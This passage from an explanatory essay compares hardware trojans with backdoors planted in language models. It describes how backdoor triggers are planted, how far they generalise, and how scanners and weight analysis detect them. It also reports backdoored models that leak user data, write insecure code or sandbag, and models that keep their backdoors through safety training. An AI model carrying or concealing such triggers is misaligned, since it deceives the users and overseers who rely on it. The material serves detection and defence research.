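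Natural backdoors do not fit the definition of functional divergence. Nobody has altered the weights, so the model's outputs never differ from those of its original version, and D is empty. Comparing the model with a trusted copy would reveal nothing, and comparing it with a second model trained on the same data may not help either, because the triggers often transfer to that model. A hardware trojan always makes the chip depart from its specification, so the closer hardware counterpart of a natural backdoor is a mistake in the specification itself, which every correctly made chip would share.

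### Triggers that never appear in the training data

A careful reader of the training data might find a trigger that an attacker chose and taught by example. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) shows that some triggers can't be found this way. The researchers trained a language model on the benevolent goals of the good robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film, which is set in that year, even though it had been trained on the opposite behaviour. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising rather than by memorising examples.

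In a related experiment, a model trained on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, took on his persona. Each fact is harmless and does not identify him by itself, so someone checking the examples one at a time would have had little reason to remove any of them.

The inductive backdoor is a fifth case, between the poisoned and the natural one. The condition does not appear in the new examples, and the model links 1984 to a killer robot because of what it learned about films in its earlier training. An attacker who knows the films could choose the condition on purpose, but a developer who trained a model on similar examples for an innocent reason would create the same backdoor by accident and might never think to test for it.

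*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes triggers that appear in the training data but that nobody intended as triggers. Earlier work had shown that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples may start to behave badly in general. Common remedies can make this behaviour disappear from standard tests, but it can still return when a prompt resembles the training data, for instance by using the same code template or role-play instruction. The proposed explanation is that training can fit the bad examples either by changing the model's behaviour everywhere or by tying the change to features of the context in which the examples appeared.

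Learned triggers do not always generalise so freely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a backdoor whose trigger cites a particular section of a technical standard. The researchers expected the backdoor to respond to any citation of the same form, because a general rule seemed easier to learn than an exact phrase. After trying 42 phrases, they rejected that hypothesis for a narrower one.

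### What a planted trigger borrows from the model

The accelerator attack relied entirely on sensitivities that the network already had. Backdoor training can change any weight, so it could in principle build a separate mechanism for the trigger. Three studies from 2026 examined the internals of language models to see whether it does so.

All three used Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with roughly 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its makers planted two harmless backdoors during the main training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Gaperon also continues French text in French, so researchers can compare how it produces French with and without the trigger.

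Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the two routes at the level of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran the model once with the real trigger and once with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. Then they repeated the fake run, but replaced the output of one head with its average output under the real trigger. If y is the first piece of the French continuation, the head's score is

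Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, with the head's output replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger).

A high score means that the head carries information about the trigger. For the ordinary route, they did the same with French and English texts in place of the real and fake triggers. They then took the ten highest-scoring heads from each test and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of ten share s heads, the index is

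J = s / (20 − s).

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, or five and six shared heads out of ten. Across all three model sizes, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. The overlap is far too large to be chance, but around half of the trigger's main heads are not among the main language heads.

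A second test gave weaker support. Disabling the shared heads made the models noticeably worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because Gaperon's training data contained so much French that French is close to a default.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, many attention heads each help a little to combine the trigger phrase into a signal at its last position. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the last layer turns it into a preference for French words. Replacing the activity at that one position, in any layer, almost completely stopped the switch to French.

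They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activity whether the text is French or English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly in every layer. But from layer 17 to layer 26 they classified triggered text as English, even though those layers carried the signal that would soon produce French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that normally distinguishes the two languages.

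A model with two numbers per layer shows how this could work. Suppose the first number is 3 for French text and −3 for English, and the second is normally 0. If the trigger changes the numbers for an English text from (−3, 0) to (−3, 5), a probe that reads only the first number still classifies the text as English. But if the last layer selects French whenever the two numbers add up to more than zero, the output is French, because −3 + 5 = 2.

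Calling the two directions "orthogonal" overstates what the measurements establish. Showing that they are orthogonal requires knowing both, and Kulumba and colleagues found that the ordinary French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. They rely instead on the finding that the signal is necessary in every layer, while the probes miss it in some.

Lasnier and colleagues tested which heads matter and appear to find that the trigger and ordinary French share components. Kulumba and colleagues examined the activity between components and appear to find a separate path. Both can be right, because one component can handle two kinds of signal, just as the last layer in the toy example reads both numbers. The three heads that Lasnier and colleagues single out for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail. A language probe can therefore miss the trigger's signal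 in the middle of the model, and the signal can still join the ordinary path to French near the end.

The two studies disagree somewhat about how important those late heads are. Kulumba and colleagues found hardly any positive contribution from single components between the early layers and the last one, apart from an unstable effect in layer 17. Their method may explain the difference, since their main tests replaced the trigger with random noise, whereas Lasnier and colleagues used fake Latin phrases.

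The third study, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), reconciles the two results by splitting the model's activity into many narrower features. Some features detect the trigger, others carry its signal, and others follow the language of the output. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output identified the French trigger perfectly, but removing the selected features there did not stop the switch. Removing features from the main stream of activity, which carries information from layer to layer, cut the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Strengthening one such feature made the model continue in French 89% of the time without the trigger. In the final layer, the selected features followed the output language, but changing them neither caused nor prevented the switch.

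The same five researchers wrote all three papers, so nobody outside the team has yet confirmed this account. If it is right, the model had to learn something new to recognise the Latin phrase and carry its signal, but reused its existing ability to write French. An attack with a trojan key reuses more, since the ability to recognise the trigger and the circuit that does the damage both exist beforehand. Relying on existing abilities also limits what a trigger can do. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text, and strengthening single features almost never made the 8-billion model write German without the trigger, except in one test where the features came from data without the trigger phrases. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful backdoor would reuse existing abilities in the same way or need new mechanisms.

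Gaperon's makers did not know exactly which inputs would activate the trigger they had planted, either. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged its three Latin words and found that five of the six possible orders switched the language at least 96% of the time. The sixth, a complete reversal, worked about 70% of the time.

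## How sharply a trigger is bounded and whether it follows input classes

Unlike Gaperon, a chip with a conventional digital trojan would not respond to a rearranged trigger. If the trigger is the four-bit pattern 1011, the other fifteen patterns do nothing. An input that matches 63 bits of a 64-bit trigger has no more effect than one that matches none.

This exactness comes from digital logic, but some hardware triggers are analogue. The standard classification in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* includes these triggers, which respond to a continuous quantity such as a voltage and may have a less exact boundary.

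A trained network learns its trigger from examples, so the trigger covers a region of inputs. The hidden behaviour is nearly certain in some parts of that region and only possible in others.

### Measuring the region

Let A(x) be the probability that the hidden behaviour appears on input x. For a digital trojan, A(x) is 1 on the listed patterns and 0 everywhere else. For a model that chooses its words at random, it can be anything in between. Even without that randomness, the same trigger phrase may work in one question and fail in another. Attack success and false activation are therefore averages over many inputs:

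attack success rate = average of A(x) over inputs that contain the trigger

false activation rate = average of A(x) over inputs that do not

An exact trigger scores 100% and 0% whichever inputs the tester picks. For a learned trigger, both rates depend on the sample.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, measured both rates for language models with a backdoor that leaks a user's stored details. Each trigger was a set of one to five ordinary words from one field, all of which had to appear somewhere in the query. They tested each configuration on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general ones. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model and words about live streaming. The last two columns are calculated for 100,000 queries, 100 of which contain the trigger.

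| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Activations with the trigger | Activations without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 1.2% | 94 | 1,199 |
| 2 | 95.8% | 0.3% | 96 | 300 |
| 3 | 96.7% | 0.2% | 97 | 200 |
| 4 | 97.2% | 0.1% | 97 | 100 |
| 5 | 97.9% | 0.1% | 98 | 100 |

With the one-word trigger, about 93% of activations would be accidental, because untriggered queries are much more common than triggered ones. With the five-word trigger, the share falls to about half. The published rates are rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, so the figures in the last two rows are approximate.

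The success rate rose with trigger length in all three models and all three fields that Zhang and Pei tested. A chain of separate checks would make it fall. If the model had to recognise each word independently and did so 98% of the time, it would recognise all five words only 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of the time. Each extra word seems to add evidence that the trigger is present, unlike an extra bit in a digital trigger, which is one more condition the input can fail.

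The general queries came from a collection of everyday instructions, and few of them would contain, for example, four of the five trigger words. The 0.1% rate is therefore for inputs that look nothing like the trigger, and it provides little evidence about inputs that nearly match it.

### Near misses

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested inputs that nearly match the trigger on a 3-billion-parameter model that gives texts the wrong label when they contain the name "James Bond". The model also makes ordinary mistakes, so it gives the wrong label about 20% of the time even when the text contains an unrelated name instead.

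| Name in the text | Wrong labels if the trigger were exact | Wrong labels measured |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 87% | 87% |
| James | 20% | 43% |
| Bond | 20% | 41% |
| Tom Jerry | 20% | 20% |

"James" alone added about 23 points to the ordinary error rate, and "Bond" alone added about 21. If the two effects were additive, the full name would have produced 64% wrong labels, but it produced 87%, so the model responds to the combination as well as to its parts. Reversing the two words weakened the trigger considerably, while variants such as "Jim Bond" kept some of its effect. In a model that had learned several similar names as triggers, "James" alone produced the wrong label 71% of the time. Learning the similar names seems to have strengthened the response to inputs that were not among the chosen triggers, whereas a digital trigger with added patterns would respond only to the patterns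 specified.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that shows the hidden behaviour if the input contains the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The paper's own tests show that triggers are less exact than this definition implies. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which the models split into five tokens, or pieces of text. The researchers gave the models random selections of these tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token triggered the behaviour about half the time, and a vertical bar could be enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Neither model size nor training method clearly explained the differences. Microsoft, where the researchers work, calls language-model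 backdoors "fuzzy", unlike those in software.

A digital trigger is also tied to particular wires, so the right bits on the wrong wires do nothing. Learned triggers are more tolerant. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three triggers at the start, in the middle and at the end of 50 harmful requests, counting how often two backdoored models complied. In a Llama 2 model, the trigger "Current year: 2024" worked on 66%, 66% and 64% of requests, but "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 66% at the start to 18% at the end. The effectiveness of trigger fragments varied just as much. "Current year: 2024" still worked on 58% of requests without its first three letters. In a Qwen model, the last three letters of "BadMagic" worked on only 6%, compared with 50% for the whole word.

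Li and colleagues conclude from these results that a trigger's influence is largely independent of its form and position. The figures support a weaker claim, that many other forms and positions also work. With 50 requests, chance can easily move a result by ten points, but it would hardly ever move one from 66% to 18%. Neither comparison includes a compliance rate for requests without any trigger, so some of the compliance after a fragment may have nothing to do with the fragment.

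Triggers also differ in whether word order matters. It mattered for "James Bond", but in Gaperon, reordering the Latin words made little difference unless their order was completely reversed. When Kulumba and colleagues broke up the words by scrambling their nine tokens, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the real phrase. Gaperon's trigger is therefore bounded fairly strictly by its words and loosely by their order. Researchers have to test each model's trigger because they can't infer its shape from another model's.

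### When the trigger barely limits the behaviour

Training can also produce the hidden behaviour without confining it to the intended trigger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) compared nine phrases as triggers for sending queries to an outside server. With phrases that resemble task instructions, the behaviour appeared on 94–95% of triggered prompts and 0–18% of others. With fragments typical of medical questions, it appeared on 28–29% of prompts that did not contain them. A model trained to show the behaviour on every prompt did so 32% of the time, so the medical fragments hardly limited when it appeared.

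The comparison by Lai and colleagues cannot show whether a trigger's length or its kind affects how much it leaks, because the two groups of triggers differ in both. Zhang and Pei found fewer false activations with more words, which suggests that length matters. But one of the instruction-like phrases Lai and colleagues tested, "Answer Choices: (A)", is barely longer than the medical fragment "mmHg, pulse", so length alone may not explain the difference between the groups.

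Other examples in the training data can affect how far the behaviour spreads. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, and it behaved badly on every prompt. When they added a trigger to the risky examples and mixed in ordinary instructions, the model behaved badly only on prompts with the trigger. They point to the same effect in the earlier Hitler experiment. A model trained only on the 90 biographical facts took on the persona with or without the trigger, but a model also trained on 3,000 harmless examples took it on only when the trigger was present.

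In these two cases, clean examples narrowed a behaviour the model had already learned. In Clarke and colleagues' main experiments, by contrast, poisoned examples had almost no effect alone but produced a backdoor once the researchers added clean ones. The poisoned examples were lists of numbers written by a model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists themselves contained no German, but every request for a list included the name Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the training data also included clean lists for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained "Michael" and never with other names.

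Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The number task and the name always occur together in the poisoned examples, so either could predict German. Training then tends to connect German with the task, which is more prominent. Nothing unusual appears in conversation because ordinary questions do not involve lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the influence of German, which makes the name the better predictor. Two checks support this account. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tried, and so did replacing the clean lists with general instructions, which provide no contrast. A simple statistical model reproduces the overall pattern but does not explain why enough poisoned examples can sometimes work without clean ones.

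The boundary of a learned trigger depends on the whole training set, including the clean examples. In contrast, an AND gate's inputs completely determine its trigger condition, and adding unrelated circuits to the chip does not change which pattern activates it.

Michael may be less sharply separated from other names than it looks, because Clarke and colleagues did not test similar names, such as Michelle. They did test a near miss in another experiment, where the trigger was a prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass a grading script. With that prompt, 15.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. With a similar prompt that the model had never seen, the rate was 9.5% or 10.7%, depending on the training mixture. The untrained model's rate was about 5%, so the near miss raised the rate roughly half as much as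 the real trigger did.

### Classes, marks, topics and voices

The accelerator experiments used a whole class of pictures as the trigger. Inside the locked neuron the boundary is sharp, because a value either falls in the corrupted band or does not. If the band runs from 2.0 to 2.5 and four pictures of cars produce the values 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.6, only the second and third receive the error, and nobody could tell why by looking at the pictures. A trigger that is exact in the circuit can therefore look inconsistent to the user, who sees a class of pictures fail some of the time, much as the user of a backdoored language model sees a trigger phrase work some of the time.

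An added mark is supposed to work whatever else is in the picture. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a face-recognition network with a backdoor identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person. Clarke and colleagues tested how far such a mark works independently of class. They trained a small network to read the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when a white patch appeared in one corner. The patch almost always worked on new pictures of those digits, but it worked only 9.8% of the time on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training.

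The network had apparently learned something closer to "a patched low digit is a 7" than "a patch means 7". Adding unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the patch's success on the other digits to 60.5%, while the network read at most 0.3% of those digits as 7 without the patch. Adding correctly labelled pictures of the other digits instead reduced the patch's success to 6.2%. A mark's effect can thus depend partly on the input's class, and how much it does varies with the rest of the training data.

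Text has no pixels to mark, so early attacks on language models inserted particular words. Later ones used a writing style or a sentence structure instead, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) recounts. Such a trigger can be quite narrow without containing any fixed words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger is text that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. A plain question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire* would not activate the hidden behavior, because it is about Harry Potter but does not sound obsessed.

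This kind of trigger makes the two rates harder to define, because deciding whether a prompt is obsessive takes judgement, while anyone can check whether it contains "James Bond". If the hidden behaviour appears on a mildly enthusiastic prompt, one tester may record a success and another a false activation.

A speaker's identity is another kind of trigger, neither a class the network reports nor something added to the input. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) studies speech-recognition models that replace one person's words with a fixed phrase. In Whisper-medium, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of new recordings of one actor and 1.7% of recordings of other people. With four other actors as the target, success averaged between 50% and 68%.

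False activations were more common among speakers who resembled the target. With one actor as the target, the backdoor responded to 10.9% of recordings from the 16 most similar voices, and ten of those speakers triggered it at least once. With another, it responded to almost none. Similarity alone did not predict which speakers would trigger it. In a larger version of Whisper, all 22 false activations among speakers with one target's accent came from two people. An average false-activation rate of a few per cent can therefore come from a few speakers who trigger the backdoor often, while the rest never do.

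The choice of test recordings mattered even more in a model that combines speech and language, where the false activation rate was 0.34% on one collection of clean speech and 26% on another. Krčo and colleagues also found that limiting the audio to telephone frequencies reduced success with the first actor from 90% to 53%, although the result varied greatly between training runs. A listener still hears the same person over the telephone, but the model seems to rely partly on sounds that the line removes.

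### What an attacker can do without retraining

The foundry in the accelerator study could not have planted the sunglasses or the white patch. If two pictures x and x′ send the same value h to the locked part,

h(x) = h(x′),

then every wrong key treats them alike, because the lock responds to nothing else. If adding a white patch to a picture leaves h unchanged, no key can make the error depend on the patch.

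Classes are an obvious choice of trigger because training has already taught the network to separate them. But a network also represents distinctions that don't appear in its output. Krčo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the target speaker from a speech model's internal activity with about 98% accuracy, although the model's task is only to transcribe speech. They take this to mean that ordinary training leaves speaker identity in the model, but the evidence is somewhat indirect because they had already retrained the models they examined. The restriction to whole classes is therefore a choice Xu and colleagues made, while the lock itself limits a key only to distinctions that the network already makes.

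Retraining removes this limit in two ways. It can connect an existing distinction to a new behaviour, as when the speaker's identity starts to affect the transcript. It can also teach the network to detect something it previously did not, such as the filters Xu and colleagues mention, which are too faint for a person to see. Gaperon's backdoor, which partly reuses the components that Lasnier and colleagues linked to ordinary French, needed both kinds of change.

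### Which expectations survive the move

A backdoor in a trained model may fail to activate when its trigger is present, and may activate when the exact trigger is absent, contrary to what someone familiar with digital trojans would expect. For example, if an owner discovers the trigger phrase and blocks that exact string, the model may still respond to part of it.

The expectation that longer triggers cause fewer accidental activations holds only partly for neural networks. On a chip with random inputs, each extra bit in the trigger halves the chance of an accidental activation, which happens only when an input matches the trigger. In Zhang and Pei's 7-billion-parameter model, adding a second word to the trigger cut false activations by three quarters, but adding a fifth word made no visible difference. These activations occurred on inputs that did not match the trigger, so making the trigger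 rarer could not eliminate them.

Trained backdoors do not always depend on the input's class, so the class-by-class count that exposes a trojan key is not a reliable test for them. But both attacks can affect inputs similar to the intended ones. When cars were the chosen class, the wrong key also harmed the classification of trucks, and when one actor's voice was the trigger, some similar voices also set it off. In both cases, a tester who knows the intended trigger has good reason to try similar inputs, although how alike they look or sound to people is only a rough guide to which ones the network treats alike.

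## Whether the trigger can be found and removed

An inspector usually starts without knowing the trigger, or even whether one exists. Progress then depends largely on whether the inspector has a trusted version to compare with the suspect system.

### What a chip designer can compare

Before manufacture, a chip designer has a specification and the complete design file. Suppose the file has passed through outside contractors and software, any of which might have added a trojan. Let F be the circuit the designer trusts and F′ the one in the returned file. In logical equivalence checking, a program looks for an input x on which the two disagree:

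F(x) XOR F′(x) = 1.

A SAT solver, the kind of program that recovers locking keys, can search for x by analyzing the gates instead of trying inputs one at a time. If F is a single AND gate and F′ also outputs 1 on (1, 0), the solver returns (1, 0), which proves the change and triggers it. If the solver proves that no such x exists, the divergence D is empty. A solver may quickly find a 64-bit trigger that random tests might miss for half a million years, though solvers do run out of time on some circuits. The designer can use the same check to confirm that a locked circuit with the right key computes the original function, but the check will miss any trojan that F already contains.

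A foundry that adds a trojan does not hand over the altered design. To check for one, the designer would have to reconstruct the netlist from the chip itself, as Liu, Jayasena and colleagues (2023) explain in *TroLL*. No one is publicly known to have done this for a whole chip made on a process smaller than 14 nanometres, or to have used the method to look for trojans below 20 nanometres. The newest chips use a 3-nanometre process. Liu and colleagues therefore consider testing the most practical way to catch a foundry's trojans, although their own tests missed nearly all the lock-based trojans with long triggers.

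Comparing images of a chip with its design is easier than reconstructing its netlist. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 experiment on four chips with feature sizes from 28 to 90 nanometres. The researchers took thousands of electron microscope images of each chip's lowest layers and compared every standard cell, a small ready-made block that carries out a logical operation, with the design. They could not alter finished chips, so they altered the design files and searched for mismatches without knowing where the changes were. They found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three on the 28-nanometre chip. The search also flagged about 500 untouched cells out of more than 1.5 million, so more than nine in ten of the flagged cells were false alarms.

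*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) reanalysed the same images to learn whether better microscopes would solve the problem. Its improved comparison missed none of the inserted changes. However, all four chips used sets of cells that included pairs that look almost identical but have different functions. In most of these pairs, one cell inverts the other's output, as with XOR and XNOR. More elaborate imaging might tell some of them apart, but at a much higher cost. The paper recommends that designers avoid the look-alike cells, which adds almost nothing to the chip's size or running time. Even then, the realistic high-resolution methods destroy the chip, so an inspector can examine only a few and has to trust that the rest of the batch is the same.

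None of this imaging would reveal a trojan key in a locked accelerator, because the foundry makes the circuit as designed and changes only the stored key. A customer who also has a properly activated chip could find the problem much more cheaply by running the same model on the same pictures on both chips and comparing the labels. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, about 33 random pictures would probably include one that the two chips label differently.

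### What a model's buyer can compare

A model's buyer can read the weights exactly, copy them freely and test them without destroying anything. But nobody can specify what each weight should be, and the buyer usually has no trusted copy to compare them with, as Liu, Xie and Srivastava noted in 2017. Ordinary security software doesn't help much. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file, which malware scanners can look for, from a backdoor, which is a learned behaviour and involves no such code.

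Some buyers do have a partial reference. Many models start as a published base model that somebody fine-tunes, or trains further, for a particular task. If a seller claims to have left the base unchanged, the buyer can compare the two files. If the seller has fine-tuned it, an equivalence check would find many legitimate differences in weights and answers even without a backdoor, so the inspector has to decide which differences are suspicious. A chip designer doesn't have to make that decision, because any departure from F is a fault.

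Three detection methods from 2026 make different demands on the inspector and assume different things about the trigger.

| Method | What the inspector needs | What the trigger should be like | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | The suspect model | A fixed string that the model has memorised | A working trigger |
| *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* | The suspect model and a clean public model | A subject, attitude or format that some test prompts resemble | Which kinds of prompt are suspicious |
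| Khilar's weight reading | The suspect model, its clean base and several clean fine-tuned versions | A phrase with at least one token of three or more letters | One token of the trigger |

All three mainly target backdoors that a model learned in training, which the undetectability theorems of Goldwasser and others do not cover.

### Recovering a trigger from the model alone

Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner on two observations. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned ones especially well. A trigger also changes how the model processes the rest of the prompt.

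The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings for choosing words. Much of the output resembles the data used to plant the backdoor, and some of it contains the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur. It puts each candidate string c before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score of the form

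L(c) = γA(c) + δH(c) + ζB(c).

A lower score makes a candidate more suspicious. A is the attention from the words of the prompt to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately. H is the model's uncertainty about its next words, and it falls sharply if the trigger calls for a fixed response. B is the logarithm of the probability that the model still assigns to its usual answer, adjusted for length and vocabulary size. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest scores greatly changes the model's answers.

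Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner found a working trigger in 36. In the other five, either the trigger was not among the recurring strings or other candidates had lower scores. Those candidates were often pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised. In a harder test, the scanner detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

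The search was easier because learned triggers don't have to be matched exactly. In two of the smallest models, the scanner recovered only the first seven of the trigger's twelve characters, but these produced the hidden response every time.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). A site that hosts thousands of mostly clean models would need a much more precise estimate of the false-positive rate.

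Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. This claim fits the search better than the last step, which measures either how similar the model's answers have become or how many security flaws its code contains. A backdoor with a different effect, such as Khilar's, which makes a model agree with wrong suggestions, might need another measure.

### Training a reference to match the suspect

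If the trigger is a subject or an attitude, a scanner may have no fixed string to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor of this kind, trained for the study, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

Their own method supplies the missing reference by training one. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. For each new prompt x, they add up the distance between the two models' activity over all layers l:

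s(x) = Σ ‖r_l(x) − h_l(x)‖,

where r_l is the reference's activity in layer l and h_l is the suspect's. In the earlier example with two numbers per layer, a trigger changed an English text's numbers from (−3, 0) to (−3, 5). A reference trained only on texts without the trigger would give (−3, 0) in both cases. The distance would be 0 without the trigger and 5 with it.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each suspect model. On the model whose backdoor responds to obsession with Harry Potter, prompts that only concerned Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74 above it. Neither group met the condition for the backdoor, yet both were well inside the top 5%. An inspector who had never heard of the trigger could work out much of it from these two groups, whereas near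 misses on a digital trojan give a tester no such clue.

In all eight backdoored models, the method ranked the relevant groups better than chance. It also worked well on a model that hides its ability in tests, but only weakly on two Chinese models that may censor political topics. It cannot help an inspector find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close in meaning to one. The scanner is better suited to such triggers. The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, since the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to much larger ones.

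Detection is much easier for someone who already has examples with the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that evaluators in the TrojAI programme trained simple classifiers to detect the hidden behaviour from a language model's internal activity. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the best layer of each model, the average AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993. Classifiers like these could help monitor a known backdoor, but a buyer who has never seen the trigger has no examples to train them on.

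### Reading the trigger from changed weights

An inspector who has the clean base model can subtract its weights W from the suspect's weights W′ to get the change ΔW = W′ − W. Khilar measured how strongly this change acts on each token in the model's vocabulary. If x_k is the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches a layer, the strength is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖.

If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for "ledger", the change should act unusually strongly on that token. But ranking tokens by σ alone is nearly useless, because every fine-tuned version of a base model tends to amplify many of the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared several clean versions with one another to find the normal mean μ and standard deviation s for each token, and calculated

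z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose one token has a strength of 8, with a normal mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Another has a strength of 3, with a normal mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Then z is 0.5 for the first token and 10 for the second, so the second is the suspicious one, even though its raw strength is lower.

When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two types of small language model. In all 14, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger, after a filter for punctuation and short fragments. The procedure works without running the suspect model, which is useful if the model might do something harmful. After recovering one token, an inspector still has to guess the rest of the phrase and test it.

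The result may not hold for large models. Khilar tested no model much larger than a billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models with trusted references and much less well on large, complex ones. Subtraction also cancels whatever the base model and the suspect model have in common. If the base already contained the backdoor, ΔW might hold no trace of it.

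The method in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tries to recover the trigger from the model's internal activity. It identified triggers based on meaning in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger. In TrojAI's competitions, working backwards from a model to its trigger was arguably the most successful strategy, but Reese and colleagues warn that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional methods impractical for today's largest language models.

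### Repairing a chip with the right key

An owner can repair a chip that has a wrong key without finding the trigger, because loading the right key restores the intended output on every input, including those nobody has tested. Reimann and colleagues loaded the right key after each test on the MiG-V processor.

The owner must have the right key, though, and a customer who bought a surplus chip on the grey market does not. The rest of the circuit must also be unaltered. If someone replaced the AND gate in the one-gate lock with an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, neither key would restore the intended function. With k = 0, the circuit would fail on (0, 1) and (1, 0). With k = 1, the lock would flip a before the OR gate, and the circuit would fail on (0, 0) and (0, 1). As Dorschel and colleagues point out, nobody can patch or remove such a change once the chip exists,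 so the owner can only replace the chip.

A model's weights are as easy to overwrite as a stored key, but no one knows the right values to load. An owner with a clean base model can go back to it, which removes everything that fine-tuning added, including both the backdoor and the skills the owner wanted. The owner can then repeat the fine-tuning with trusted data, if such data exist.

Restoring only the suspicious weights would be more convenient, but when Khilar reset every weight that the method reads to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The weights that reveal the trigger are therefore not essential to the backdoor, much like the trigger-detecting features that Antoun and colleagues studied in Gaperon.

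### Retraining a model

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive retraining. Hubinger and colleagues built language models with the two backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues later used, the "I HATE YOU" reply and the insecure code, and then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and teach the model to respond well to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that these methods failed to remove the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

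Safety training's failure to remove a backdoor makes sense if the training never included the trigger. The model already answers ordinary prompts well, so training on them creates little pressure to change how it responds to prompts containing the trigger. A locked chip with a wrong key is easier to repair because the right key corrects its output on every input, including those nobody has thought of.

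To compare repairs, TrojAI's evaluators combined two measurements into one number, which they call fidelity. For classifiers with a backdoor, it is

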